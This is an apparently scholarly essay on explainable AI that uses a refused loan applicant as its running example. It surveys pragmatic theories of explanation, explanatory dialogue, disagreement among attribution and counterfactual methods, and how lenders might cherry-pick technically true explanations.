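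In fact the fire needed both. Alice can cite the roof or the drought, and either answer rules out one of Bob's four possibilities. If we set the rationality parameter to 1, so that Bob usually but not always does what seems best, he replaces his roof with a probability of 62% if Alice says nothing. If he takes her answer literally, this rises to 73% when she cites the roof but falls to 58% when she cites the drought. Citing a true cause would then be worse for him than silence. (A perfectly rational Bob would replace the roof in all three cases.)

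The right level of detail also depends on what the listener will conclude. In another example from the paper, a pigeon pecks at a scarlet target, as it would at anything red. The explanation "because it is scarlet" is true, but Bob may conclude that the pigeon ignores other reds. Similarly, if the bank counts any income below 24,000 as low but tells Ana that it refused her because she earns 19,000, she would not know how much more she needs to earn.

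### Which conditions Harding and colleagues reject

Harding and colleagues accept that the listener must already know the phenomenon, but reject Halpern and Pearl's other three conditions. They think an explanation can fail these conditions, and that explanations often meet them only because people try to be helpful with little effort.

*Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, a shorter version of the paper, gives a counterexample to the new information condition. A house has burned down. Bob knows that it had a thatched roof and that it hadn't rained, but he doesn't know whether either can cause fires. If the roof was the cause, "it had a thatched roof" is the best answer to why the house burned down, although Bob already knew that fact. A defender of Halpern and Pearl could reply that the real explanation is the new causal information the answer conveys. Their general definition does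 let an explanation include such information, but it still requires the cited fact itself to be new.

The burned house is also a counterexample to the condition that a fact must be a cause whenever it is true. Bob thinks the drought alone may have been responsible. In that situation, the roof is thatched but isn't a cause, so the condition disqualifies the roof.

They argue against minimality with a case in which Charlie and Dana have both drunk Bob's milk, and either could have emptied the carton alone. Naming one of them would satisfy Halpern and Pearl's definition, but Bob wants to confront everyone responsible, so naming both is better. If Bob thinks the three possibilities are equally likely, the longer answer is worth 1 to him and the shorter one 0.5, by the paper's figures. Alice should therefore give the longer answer unless the extra words reduce its value by more than 0.5.

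By this reasoning, the bank should mention Ana's debt if the mistake this would prevent matters more than the extra words. But the model doesn't include a way to measure how much either matters, so somebody has to choose the numbers.

### The manipulation game

The speaker often doesn't know what the listener will do with an explanation. For these cases, Harding and colleagues suppose that the listener plays a manipulation game. The listener chooses one variable to change, and then faces various ways the world might have been, weighted by their probability. He scores a point whenever changing his variable changes the outcome.

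Suppose 10% of houses have thatched roofs and there is a drought 90% of the time. If a fire needs both a thatched roof and a drought, changing one matters only when the other is present. If either is enough, changing one matters only when the other is absent.

| Variable the listener changes | Fire needs both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Roof | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Drought | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Bob treats the four possibilities as equally likely, so he will choose whichever variable Alice cites. She should therefore cite the roof if the fire needed both the roof and the drought, and the drought if either was enough. This agrees with the experiments in which people preferred unusual causes when an outcome needed both causes, and ordinary causes when either was enough. A pragmatic listener who knows that droughts are common can also infer, if Alice cites the roof, that fires probably need both.

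We can apply the same game to the bank's rule. Suppose 10% of applicants have a missed payment, 60% have a low income and 30% have high debt, all independently. Changing whether an applicant has a missed payment alters the decision for 72% of applicants, compared with 7% for income and 4% for debt. A bank that could cite only one cause should therefore cite the missed payment, which would give Ana good advice.

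But the game is a poor guide to what the bank should say next. Income scores higher than debt, yet raising Ana's income alone wouldn't get her the loan, because her debt is high. The scores are based on all the applicants she might have been, without regard to her actual file. The listener can also change only one variable at a time, so the game can't show that she could get the loan by fixing her income and debt together. Harding and colleagues point out that if we weight the possibilities by how close they are to the actual situation, the score becomes Quillien and Lucas's measure of causal strength. That would take Ana's own file into account, but the listener could still change only one variable at a time.

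### Correcting the user's picture of the system

Some AI systems produce plans instead of decisions. A planning program has a description of the starting conditions, the goal and the available actions, including what each action requires, changes and costs. It looks for the series of actions that reaches the goal at the lowest total cost. A user with a different description in mind may think another plan is better.

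Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, propose that the system should explain its plan by making the smallest correction to the user's beliefs about the planning problem that would make the plan look optimal to the user. Alternatively, the system could switch to a plan the user would expect, but that plan may be worse or impossible to carry out.

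Their example is a real robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves, or it may topple over. To carry a block elsewhere, it picks up the block, tucks its arm, moves and puts the block down. The user doesn't know that the robot has to tuck its arm, so they expect only the other three actions.

The user doesn't know three facts: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a lowered body, and tucking the arm also lowers the body. The robot has to tell them only the first. Once they know it, the shortest plan they can think of also has four actions, so the robot's plan makes sense to them.

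To find this correction, a program starts from the user's description and changes one item at a time until the system's plan becomes optimal. Each change has to agree with the system's own description, so the program can't use a falsehood to justify the plan unless that description is wrong.

The smallest correction can fail to explain the plan once the user learns more. Suppose the user later learns that the robot must lower its body before moving, but not that tucking the arm lowers it. The plan now seems to be missing a step. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction can undo it. A monotonic explanation here would add that tucking the arm also lowers the body. A system could also list every difference between the two descriptions, but for most real systems the list would be far too long.

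For Ana's loan application, the method would correct whichever belief kept her from expecting the refusal, whether about her record or about the rule. But if she already expected the refusal for the wrong reason, the method would leave her mistake uncorrected, because it makes only the smallest correction needed for her to expect the outcome.

Later work has kept the idea but shown that it leaves questions open. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines an explanation as an update to the user's model that makes the robot's best plan also the best plan in that model. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that several corrections can tie for smallest, and reports that users value some more than others even when they are equivalent in theory. An empirical follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*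 (2018), says that a description of the user's beliefs is hard to use well even when one is available, because people's abilities and preferences also matter.

In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), the user takes a more active part by asking contrastive questions, each of which adds a constraint to the planning problem. Someone who asks why Fetch doesn't keep its arm out is in effect asking for a plan in which it does, so the system doesn't have to guess which alternative the user has in mind.

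### What these models take for granted

Harding and colleagues assume that the speaker wants only to help the listener and knows exactly what caused the phenomenon. They say future work could drop both assumptions. A bank may have interests of its own, and a program that explains a neural network often lacks information about the true causes.

A speaker's ignorance misleads a listener more when the listener reasons about what the speaker left out. If Alice didn't know about the birthday, Bob would still take her silence as evidence that it didn't matter, and he would be wrong. A user who knows that the explainer is unsure can allow for this, so an explanation program should probably list the causes it checked.

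The models also require more knowledge of the user than most explainers have. In the 2025 model, the speaker can be unsure what the listener wants to do, but she knows what he believes and how likely he thinks each situation is. The bank doesn't know these things about Ana. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the system has the user's description in the same formal language as its own, although they say that in practice it would have to learn it. They also assume that the user is as good at planning as the program. A person who accepts that Fetch must tuck its arm might still not see why its route through a crowded warehouse is the best one.

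Harding and colleagues also assume that the listener already has the right variables in mind, though they acknowledge that explanations are often most useful when they introduce something the listener had never considered. If Ana doesn't know that phone companies report late bills to credit agencies, none of the situations she considers possible will be the true one.

It is also hard to write down everything a user might believe. Three yes-or-no inputs can be combined in eight ways, but 256 rules could assign a yes-or-no decision to each combination. Twenty inputs have over a million combinations, and far too many rules to list.

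There is little evidence that these models would help real users. Harding and colleagues show that their model reproduces patterns others had found in experiments, but they chose the numbers in their examples for illustration and report no new experiment. Chakraborti and colleagues tested how efficiently their algorithms ran on randomly generated problems. For now, the models may be more useful for checking explanations than for writing them. The bank could list a few beliefs applicants commonly hold and work out what someone with each belief would conclude from a draft letter.

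### Is communication peripheral to explanation?

Many philosophers would say that all of this concerns how people talk about explanations, not what explanations are. According to Michael Strevens, a set of causal facts explains a phenomenon, and when we explain something to somebody, we try to convey some of those facts. In a 2008 book, he compares a philosopher who studies the conventions of communication to an astronomer who studies how the atmosphere distorts starlight, but only to see the stars more clearly. Carl Craver similarly calls questions about communication interesting but "downstream" from the question of what explains what.

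A phenomenon depends on a great many things, and Potochnik argues in *Scientific Explanation* that we can't say which of them explain it until we know what the audience wants to understand. She agrees with Strevens and Craver that an explanation must cite something the phenomenon really depends on, and that our interests don't change the facts.

Strevens could accept that the audience chooses the phenomenon and the foil, so Potochnik offers an example in which both stay the same. Vampire bats that have fed well share blood with bats that haven't, and the question is why they share selectively instead of not sharing. One answer is that any bat may fail to find food and starve, and bats that share do better because others later share with them. Another would describe how the habit passes between generations, through genes or learning. Biologists who study natural selection want the first kind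 of answer and don't consider the second an explanation.

Potochnik denies that the biologists are asking different questions in the same words. In Potochnik's view, they are interested in different things that the trait depends on, not in different features of the trait. One could also respond, following David Lewis, that the whole explanation contains everything in the causal history and each audience gets a part of it. Potochnik answers that a whole of this kind would be little help to scientists in deciding which explanations to give.

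Potochnik also makes the stronger claim that an answer including the details of inheritance would be wrong for biologists interested in selection, because it would suggest that the effect of selection depended on those details. This is less convincing. An overlong answer could mislead people, but the explainer could also state which details matter for which question. Potochnik leaves the full defence of this claim for later work.

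Harding and colleagues quote Strevens's comparison and side with Potochnik, but their model gives some support to both. The meaning of "because" depends on what actually caused the phenomenon, whatever the listener wants. Which causes the speaker should mention then depends on how useful they are to the listener and how much effort they take to state. Harding and colleagues apply this to an old example of a fatal road accident. A doctor cites bleeding, a lawyer the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a faulty brake, and a town planner the tall bushes at the bend. Van Fraassen concluded that the relation between an explanation and what it explains changes with context. Harding and colleagues think the relation is always causal, and that the four people mention different parts of the same causal story because their audiences have different decisions to make.

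For AI systems, this division of work seems more practical, because an engineer can test what caused a refusal without knowing what the applicant believes or wants.

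## Explanation as a dialogue

The formal models of an explainer require the bank to estimate what Ana believes before it writes to her. If she can reply, the bank can start with a rough guess and let her correct it. Researchers argued for such dialogue in the 1980s, after seeing that most users learned little from programs that could only display their own reasoning.

### What MYCIN could answer

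Doctors who used MYCIN, an expert system for choosing antimicrobial drugs, could ask it "Why?" and "How?". *Explanation and dialogue* (Gilbert, 1989) describes how MYCIN worked backwards from a possible conclusion to the facts that would establish it, and asked the doctor for any it lacked. If the doctor asked "Why?", meaning "Why do you want to know?", the program displayed the goals it was still working on. If the doctor asked "How?" after it had reached a conclusion, it displayed the steps that had led there. The program needed both lists for its own reasoning, so the explanations were easy to produce.

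Gilbert found four faults in these early answers. They mirrored the structure of the program's rules, which people often found hard to follow. They were long-winded because they included arithmetic steps and repeated some deductions. They gave every detail even when the user wanted an overview. They also were not adapted to what the user already knew or expected.

A record of this kind also shows only how the rules applied to one case. A reader has to know the rules already to learn anything general from it, so Gilbert thought it more useful to an engineer looking for errors than to a typical user. It helps even less with a question like "Why didn't you approve me?", because it omits the rules that the program tried without success. Adding them wouldn't solve the problem, since a conclusion can fail to follow for many reasons, most of them irrelevant.

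Some programs improved on this. BLAH, which Weiner described in 1980, stored assumptions about what the user knew and cut those facts from its explanations. But a program that has only one chance to explain needs an accurate picture of the user, and Gilbert doubted it could get one. People reveal little about themselves when they use a computer, and they often lack the clear plans and goals that designers attribute to them.

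Gilbert instead treated an explanation as "jointly negotiated" in a dialogue. The explainer can try an answer, see whether it works and repair it if it doesn't. The user can say what they already know, and the explainer can ask questions too.

In some conversations it is hard to say who is explaining, because both sides are. Suppose the bank tells Ana that she missed a payment in March, and she replies, "That must be the phone bill that went to my old address." The bank explains its refusal by citing the missed payment, and Ana then explains why she missed it.

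### Building an explanation together

More than thirty years later, Främling, Lim and Rohlfing (2023) similarly argued, in a report on a research meeting titled *Social Explainable AI*, that the explainer and the user should actively develop an explanation together, instead of the user receiving it ready-made. At the meeting, Rohlfing summarised six reviews of XAI and concluded that researchers often sort users into groups with different needs, but that few systems can adapt to one person during an exchange.

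Supporters of this view call the process co-construction. The explainer's part is monitoring, or watching for signs of what the user has understood, and scaffolding, or adjusting the help to fit. The term "scaffolding" comes from research on how adults help children with a task. The adult gives more help when the child struggles and less as the child learns to manage alone.

We can describe the process as a loop. At time t, the explainer has a goal G(t), what the user should understand, and an estimate M(t) of what the user understands so far. The explainer can't observe understanding directly, so it infers M(t) from the user's questions, nods and puzzled looks. It compares M(t) with G(t) and uses the difference to choose what help to give next. After the user responds, the explainer revises M and sometimes G. For example, the bank may begin with the goal of helping Ana understand the refusal,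 then find that she mainly wants to know what to do next.

The user can also scaffold the explainer. If Ana says she knows about the missed payment but thought it was harmless, the bank no longer has to work out what she knows and believes about it.

There is some evidence that monitoring matters. The psychologists Clark and Krych found that pairs who could not monitor each other during a joint task made eight times as many errors as pairs who could, though the task was not explaining. The loop also doesn't specify which signals show understanding or how to measure the difference between M and G, which a programmer would most need to know. In a video shown at the 2023 meeting, a listener's gestures and other feedback reveal both understanding and misunderstanding as someone explains a board game. A program that receives only typed text would miss most of this feedback.

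### Ana's second question

Suppose that Ana phones the bank and asks why the model refused her. An adviser gives her the same answer as the letter.

"I'm starting a better-paid job next month," Ana says. "Would you approve me then?"

"No," says the adviser. "You have high debt as well, and the model also refuses anyone with a missed payment and high debt."

Ana's low income was a reasonable answer to the first question but not to the second, because she has now supposed that her income will rise. The relevant cause is now her debt, which the bank had left out. The adviser couldn't have known to explain this second, imagined refusal until Ana mentioned the job.

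This doesn't fit well with a definition in which the phenomenon comes first and the explainer alone picks the causes. Ana asked about her income because the adviser had cited it, so the adviser's choice of causes helped determine the next phenomenon. Ana also influenced the choice of causes, because she set her income aside and so made her debt the cause to mention. A defender of the definition could reply that the phone call contains two explanations, each with its own phenomenon, and that the dialogue only supplies the questions. That works for each answer taken separately, but it leaves out how the first answer shaped Ana's question and how her question shaped the second answer.

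Some supporters of co-construction go further and say that the thing to be explained may not exist before the conversation. This seems too strong for Ana's case, because the model refused her before the call. The conversation settles only which question about the refusal the adviser should answer.

### A space for the user to explore

One way to give users more of the choice is to let them explore a large amount of material themselves. Sovrano and Vitali designed a tool that does this, based on a theory the philosopher Peter Achinstein published in 1983. For Achinstein, explaining is an illocutionary act, something we do by speaking, such as making a promise. To explain is to answer a question with the intention of making the matter understandable. What makes it understandable depends on the listener, so an explanation may cite causes, show a logical connection or do something else.

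Because an intention is hard to program, Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *From Philosophy to Interfaces*, replace it with answers to general questions the user has not asked, such as why, how, what for and when. They compare this to a university lecture, where students can learn from an overview before they know enough to ask questions.

This changes the theory a good deal. A program could answer a hundred questions nobody asked without intending anyone to understand, so the success of such a tool supports its design more than it supports Achinstein's account of explaining.

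The tool works in five steps:

1. It takes a collection of documents and picks out the concepts they mention, such as "credit inquiry".
2. It links these concepts into a network, using the sentences that connect them, and groups them by type.
3. For each concept, a language model scores how well each passage answers the general questions, and the program files the best passages under them.
4. It condenses the passages into summaries that the user can expand.
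5. It turns the concepts into clickable links, except for everyday words and concepts that don't connect any others.

The user starts with an ordinary explanation, clicks on a word, reads an overview and clicks again. Sovrano and Vitali call everything the user can reach this way the explanatory space, and they regard an explanation as a path through it. Two people who start from the same sentence can therefore end up with different explanations.

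They tested the tool on a copy of an IBM demonstration in which a neural network refuses a loan to a customer called John. A static page lists what he would have to change. Of the 97 people in the analysis, 48 used this page and 49 used a version with the clickable overviews. Everyone answered seven questions. The group with the static page could also search the web, so both groups had access to similar information.

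The group with the overviews gave more correct answers (p = 0.036 in a one-sided test). Their median time was about two minutes longer and they seemed slightly less satisfied, but neither difference was statistically significant. None of the seven questions was about why the model had refused John, and most covered background, such as what a credit inquiry is or how an account becomes delinquent. The experiment shows that the tool helped people find information, but not that they understood the refusal better.

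In a follow-up, Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering*, let users type their own questions. They recruited 68 students and compared three versions of the tool:

- a static version, with the system's output and over 50 printed pages' worth of text;
- a clickable version that answered only "how" and "why";
- a full version that answered more of the general questions and also accepted typed ones.

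Students took a multiple-choice quiz about a loan system, and 55 of them took another about a system that predicts heart disease. The main analysis included only students with middling scores on a questionnaire about how much they enjoy thinking. In the loan quiz, students with the full version gave more correct answers than those with the static one (p = 0.009). Of the main comparisons, only this one remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Satisfaction tended to rise with correct answers on the loan system, but that evidence is weaker. For heart disease, there was no clear difference in satisfaction.

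We can't tell from this how much the typed questions helped, because the full version also answered more of the general questions. Students with the full version did better than those with the "how" and "why" version even on loan questions whose answers were on the opening page, which both groups saw (p = 0.008). Sovrano and Vitali suggest that an effective explanation may need more than a sentence containing the answer. The groups were also so small that the students with the full version may have just been better at the quiz.

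### A game with fixed moves

*Information-seeking dialogue for explainable artificial intelligence* takes a stricter approach and treats the exchange as a game. The rules determine what the user may ask at each point and how the system may reply. In the running example, a classifier identifies a beer as a Blanche, a pale wheat beer. The user can make five kinds of request:

| Request | Example of what the user learns |
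|---|---|
| The reason for the prediction | The beer is pale and has low bitterness |
| Why the system didn't predict another class | It would be a stout if it were black and had high bitterness |
| The meaning of a feature | Bitterness is a harsh, acrid taste |
| The numbers behind a word | "High" bitterness runs from 47 to 250 |
| An alternative explanation | It would be a porter if it were brown and low in strength, instead of just brown |

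The user can ask for details only about the explanation under discussion, and can't ask for the same detail twice while discussing it. When the user first asks "why not" about a class, the system gives the explanation it ranks highest, and the user can then request alternatives until none are left. The game ends when the user accepts or rejects the prediction.

The user chooses the foil and can reject an explanation, but the program chooses the causes in each answer. In the version tested, the user also can't ask for another reason for the prediction itself, because the classifier was a decision tree. A decision tree reaches each prediction by a single path, so an explanation based on any other path would be inaccurate.

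Suppose the bank's tree, like the program we met earlier, checks debt only when an applicant's income is good. Ana's path ends at her low income, so a true answer to "Why?" would never mention her debt. To find out about it, she would have to go on to ask why the model hadn't approved her and go through the alternatives, one of which is that it would approve her if she had a good income and little debt.

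Participants tested the game in 60 recorded dialogues about beer styles, basketball positions and thyroid disease. Some may have contributed more than one dialogue. The dialogues averaged 14 moves and about seven minutes, though the median time was under five minutes. Users asked for explanations in 57 of the dialogues, making 331 requests in total. They asked for an alternative to nearly half of the 76 "why not" explanations they received. According to the paper, this is evidence that the explanation a system ranks first may not be the one a user wants. Some users may have asked for alternatives only out of curiosity, since another request took only a moment.

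Almost all users accepted the prediction in the end. This is weak evidence that they understood it, because the study measured acceptance instead of understanding and had no group without the dialogue. All three predictions were also correct, so users had no chance to show they could detect a mistake.

One participant in the basketball test wrote, "the system had the numbers, so I believed it from start to finish". The classifier in that test classified only 54% of its data correctly. A participant in the beer test wanted to know how accurate the system's measurements were and how probable its prediction was, but the game had no move for asking.

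### Explanations written by language models

A language model could remove some of these restrictions, because users can ask it questions in their own words. *illuMinaTE* (Swamy, Romano and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to turn the output of XAI methods into advice for students on online courses. A separate model predicts whether a student will pass, and an XAI method finds the features of the student's behaviour that mattered to the prediction. A language model then selects causes according to a theory from the social sciences, such as the abnormal conditions model, and writes a short explanation with suggestions.

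In a study with 114 university students, participants preferred these explanations to those from standard methods 89.52% of the time. But they read finished explanations and couldn't reply, so there was no dialogue. Students may also prefer a well-written explanation without understanding the prediction any better. Swamy and colleagues did simulate how performance would change if students took the actions they chose, but that tests the advice more than it tests students' understanding of the predictive model.

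One of their prompts tells the language model to select causes that the student doesn't already know about. The language model is given information about the student's behaviour, the prediction and the course, but not about what the student believes, so it has to guess, whereas in a conversation it could ask the student.

Researchers could test whether a conversation improves understanding by giving two groups the same causes, one group in a fixed text and the other in a dialogue, and asking both to predict the system's decisions in new cases. The causes would have to be known to be correct, since a fluent conversation about the wrong ones might worsen understanding.

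### Questions that users don't ask

Dialogue takes time, and seven minutes is a long time to spend on the style of a beer. Ana might gladly spend longer on a loan, but an applicant who needs an answer between shifts might not. The user also has to do the work of keeping the conversation going.

Gilbert reported in 1989 that explanations occur throughout conversations between people, but that people seldom asked computers for them, even in experiments where a hidden person was playing the computer. Users may not have asked because they didn't expect to get an explanation, though this may have changed since then. Howley and colleagues later found that students asked more questions when learning with a robot than with a human teacher, perhaps because they felt less pressure to show that they had understood.

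A willing user may still not know what to ask. Beginners tend to start with broad questions, and Sovrano and Vitali note that question-answering programs handled these worst. One student who used their full version also noticed that specific questions usually worked, while "What is...?" often didn't.

Gilbert describes a strategy people use when they don't know what a listener knows. They assume the listener knows everything necessary, and let the listener ask if something is missing. This saves a lot of effort, but it works only when the listener notices the gap. Ana's letter has no obvious gap. If she hadn't had a new job to mention, she might have thanked the adviser and hung up without learning that her debt mattered.

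So the bank should mention her debt in the letter even if she can phone. It could also print a few suggested questions, such as "Would a higher income be enough?" This would help applicants who don't know what to ask, but whoever wrote the list would decide which causes they were likely to hear about.

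## Who controls the choice of causes, and whether the stated causes are the real ones

Other people narrow down the causes Ana might hear about before anyone at the bank writes to her. Someone designs the explanation method, someone at the bank chooses it and its settings, and the law may specify what a refusal letter must contain.

Whoever chooses the causes has a lot of discretion. For example, the bank can truthfully mention either of the two smallest changes Ana could make, which are clearing her missed payment or fixing her income and debt together. The first would probably lead her to call the phone company about the old bill, and the second to look for a better-paid job.

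The people involved also want different things. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, divide people with an interest in an AI system into developers, deployers, users, affected parties and regulators. In their terms, the loan officer who operates the system is the user and Ana is an affected party. Developers want to find errors, deployers want a system that people accept and that complies with the law, and affected parties want the system to be fair. A bank that buys software written for developers may send Ana explanations meant for debugging.

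### Choices built into the method

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists five choices that can determine the result of a feature attribution. Two are what it means for an input to be absent and what the method compares the person with. The other three matter only for some methods: the path between the person and that point of comparison, which altered inputs count as nearby, and what quantity the program passes back through a network. The survey concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions.

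The choice of comparison alone can reverse the answer. The table gives Ana's Shapley values when we compare her with each of three applicants the bank would approve.

| Compared with an applicant who has | Missed payment | Low income | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three problems | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| A missed payment, a good income and little debt | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A clean record, a low income and high debt | 1 | 0 | 0 |

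Every row is correct, and whoever chooses the comparison decides whether the missed payment appears to explain everything or nothing. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, construct a similar example with two groups of people. Comparing a person with everybody instead of only with their own group moved almost all the credit from one input to another.

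A counterfactual explanation depends on how the method measures the size of a change. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out that income and time in a job have no common unit, so methods usually derive an exchange rate from the training data. In their example, a year in the job is equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's.

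Suppose that both lenders would approve an applicant if she earned $7,500 more or stayed in her job for another year. The first lender's method counts $7,500 as equal to a year and a half in the job, so waiting a year is the smaller change and she would be told to wait. The second lender's method counts it as equal to nine months, so she would be told to earn more. Neither exchange rate is based on how hard the changes would be for her.

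For Ana, a method that counts altered inputs would pick the missed payment, since the alternative alters two, her income and her debt. A method that estimated how long each change takes might pick those two instead, if the missed payment will stay on her record for years.

Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, note that programs for explaining existing models are highly modular, and that somebody must choose the components and settings for each case if the program is to be faithful. If the bank's programmer accepts the default settings, whoever wrote the software has in effect made those choices without knowing anything about loans.

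### How often methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) measured how much these choices matter through interviews with 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

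The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. One of their measures is the share of top inputs that two methods have in common. If each method lists five inputs and three appear on both lists, the agreement is 0.6. A stricter measure counts an input only if both methods rank it in the same position.

One neural network predicted risk scores for criminal defendants from seven inputs. Of the 15 pairs of explanation methods, 10 tended to rank these inputs in opposite orders for some defendants (a negative rank correlation). Disagreement was generally stronger for loan applicants, whose files had 20 inputs. For news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same position to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.

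For photographs, LIME and a Shapley method agreed closely when both scored whole regions of an image, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two methods that scored individual pixels showed almost no agreement, with a correlation of 0.001.

Some of this disagreement is to be expected because the methods often measure different things, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out. This is a better defense of the methods than of their use, since a person who receives one list of weights normally doesn't know that the question behind it was one of several.

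Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people, about half of them academics, pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP, a Shapley method, in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and Gradient × Input in only 7.0%. In about a third of their reasons, participants cited the method's theory or publication date, and in another third they said the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition seems risky because it favours explanations that confirm what the person already thought.

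The most widely quoted result is that 86% of practitioners (12 of 14) used arbitrary rules of thumb or didn't know how to resolve a disagreement. The finding is plausible, but the sample is too small to estimate how common the problem is.

Counterfactual methods can also give different explanations for the same decision. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) ran several algorithms on one applicant from an Australian credit dataset whom a model had refused. One algorithm changed only the entry for the applicant's bank account, another only the entry for other investments, and a third all 14 inputs, including the applicant's sex. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person in a German credit dataset. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports that even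 very similar methods can produce significantly different counterfactuals.

The lender also chooses the model, which can change the explanation without changing the decision. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear model and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) on the same medical data. The two agreed on 94% of predictions, but their Shapley values could differ considerably even for a patient on whom they agreed. In another test, fewer than half of the counterfactual explanations that worked for one credit model also worked for a second model that made the same decision. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines this more systematically by applying the same explanation method to models that make the same predictions.

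### What a short list of causes takes for granted

Barocas and colleagues are concerned with explanations that highlight a few inputs and leave out the rest, which includes most of what a bank might send Ana. They identify four assumptions behind the belief that such explanations help people:

- a change to an input corresponds to something the person can do;
- the training data show how changes to different inputs compare in size;
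- the person can consider this decision separately from the rest of their life;
- the model stays the same over time, rewards movement in a consistent direction and has only two possible outcomes.

Suppose a lender uses a model that considers both income and time in the current job. The lender refuses an applicant a loan and tells her only to earn more. She takes a better-paid job, which resets her time in the job, and the lender refuses her again. The explanation was true, but it didn't mention that she also needed to keep her time in the job.

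The model may also change while she is following the advice, because lenders regularly retrain their models. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) helped to popularise counterfactual explanations. According to Barocas and colleagues, it calls for the law to treat such an explanation as a promise that the applicant will get the loan if she makes the changes, even if the lender has since changed its model. This would protect her, but it would also oblige the lender to approve people it now expects to default.

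The assumption of two outcomes also lets the lender choose which loan its explanation is about, since a real lender offers loans at various interest rates. It could tell an applicant how to get an expensive loan, and she might never find out that a different change would have got her a cheap one.

To choose well for her, the lender would need to know about her health, family and plans, because these affect which changes she can make. Barocas and colleagues call this a paradox, since the explanation is supposed to increase her control over her life, but the lender can tailor it only by intruding further into that life. If she instead chooses what to share in a conversation, she avoids some of this intrusion, provided that she trusts the lender with the information.

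### Explainers whose interests oppose the user's

The formal models of explanation assumed a speaker who wants only to help. Bordt and colleagues call situations with such a speaker cooperative, and give debugging and scientific research as examples. Their main example of an adversarial situation is a refused loan. The applicant might use the explanation to challenge the decision, so the bank has a reason to choose an explanation that she can't easily challenge.

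Goethals and colleagues describe three ways to get a more convenient explanation from an unchanged model. A bank can switch to another explanation method, adjust the settings of the same method, or rerun a method that involves randomness until it produces a suitable explanation. The result is still technically correct, so the bank doesn't have to lie. Possible motives include avoiding blame, making more money, and hiding discrimination, which researchers call fairwashing.

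*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to Ana's. Bob's model refuses Alice a loan, and he tells her she would have got it if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. This is true, and when she meets both conditions she gets the loan. But the model would also have approved her first application if she had been a man. Bob had said he preferred explanations with the fewest changes, so by his own standard he should have given her this one, which changes only her sex.

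For Hinns and colleagues, an explanation is cherry-picked if it isn't the one that ranks highest under a procedure fixed in advance. The difficulty is that Bob may choose the procedure after he has seen the results. In another of their examples, a model has refused a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Two of the available explanations are:

| What would have got her the loan | Inputs changed | Distance on a common scale |
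|---|---|---|
| An income of €28,000 and being a man | 2 | 1.044 |
| An income of €26,000, a permanent job and being 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

The explanation that mentions gender ranks first if Bob counts the changes, but the other ranks first by a tiny margin if he measures the distance. Researchers routinely use both measures, so he can defend either.

Hinns and colleagues considered auditors with three levels of access, from the explanations alone to the full procedure, and found that the auditors' ability to detect cherry-picking was extremely limited in practice. On the usual measures of quality, cherry-picked explanations often differed less from honest ones than honest ones did from each other. An auditor who reruns Bob's procedure and gets the same explanation learns that the procedure can produce it, but not why Bob chose that procedure.

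Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for its decision. They are right that nothing in the model ranks the true causes of its decision by importance. But an explanation that cited Ana's library card, which is not an input to the model, would still be false.

A lender's interests can also overlap with an applicant's. The bank makes money from loans that people repay, so it has some reason to tell Ana how to qualify for one. Its interests conflict with hers most when an honest explanation would give her grounds for a complaint, as it would have in Alice's case.

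### Audits, fixed procedures and longer lists

The most direct remedy is to examine the model and ignore the explanations. Bordt and colleagues point out that to check even the simplest properties of an explanation, an auditor must be able to run the model on inputs of their choice. An auditor with that access might as well test the decisions. For example, the auditor could change "female" to "male" in Alice's file and run the model again.

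This seems right for discrimination and other questions about how a model treats people in general. It is less useful to Ana, who doesn't have access to the model and wants to know what to do next. If an auditor reported that the bank treats men and women alike, she still wouldn't learn that she has a missed payment.

A second remedy is to take the choice away from the lender by fixing the procedure in advance. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) notes that a preference order over sets of inputs can leave each person with exactly one counterfactual explanation. Hinns and colleagues recommend standard, reproducible procedures over trying to catch cherry-picking afterwards. For attributions, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist of what researchers should report about their methods.

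The drawback of a fixed procedure is that it stops honest explainers, as well as dishonest ones, from adapting the explanation. If the rule is to give the explanation with the fewest changes, Ana hears about the missed payment even if she already knows about it. Regulators could perhaps set a minimum explanation that every applicant receives and let the bank add to it when an applicant asks for more.

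*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree about it more. This would leave the bank with fewer convenient explanations to choose from. However, *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of how the settings of such methods affect flood detection in radar images, warns that methods can agree and all be wrong.

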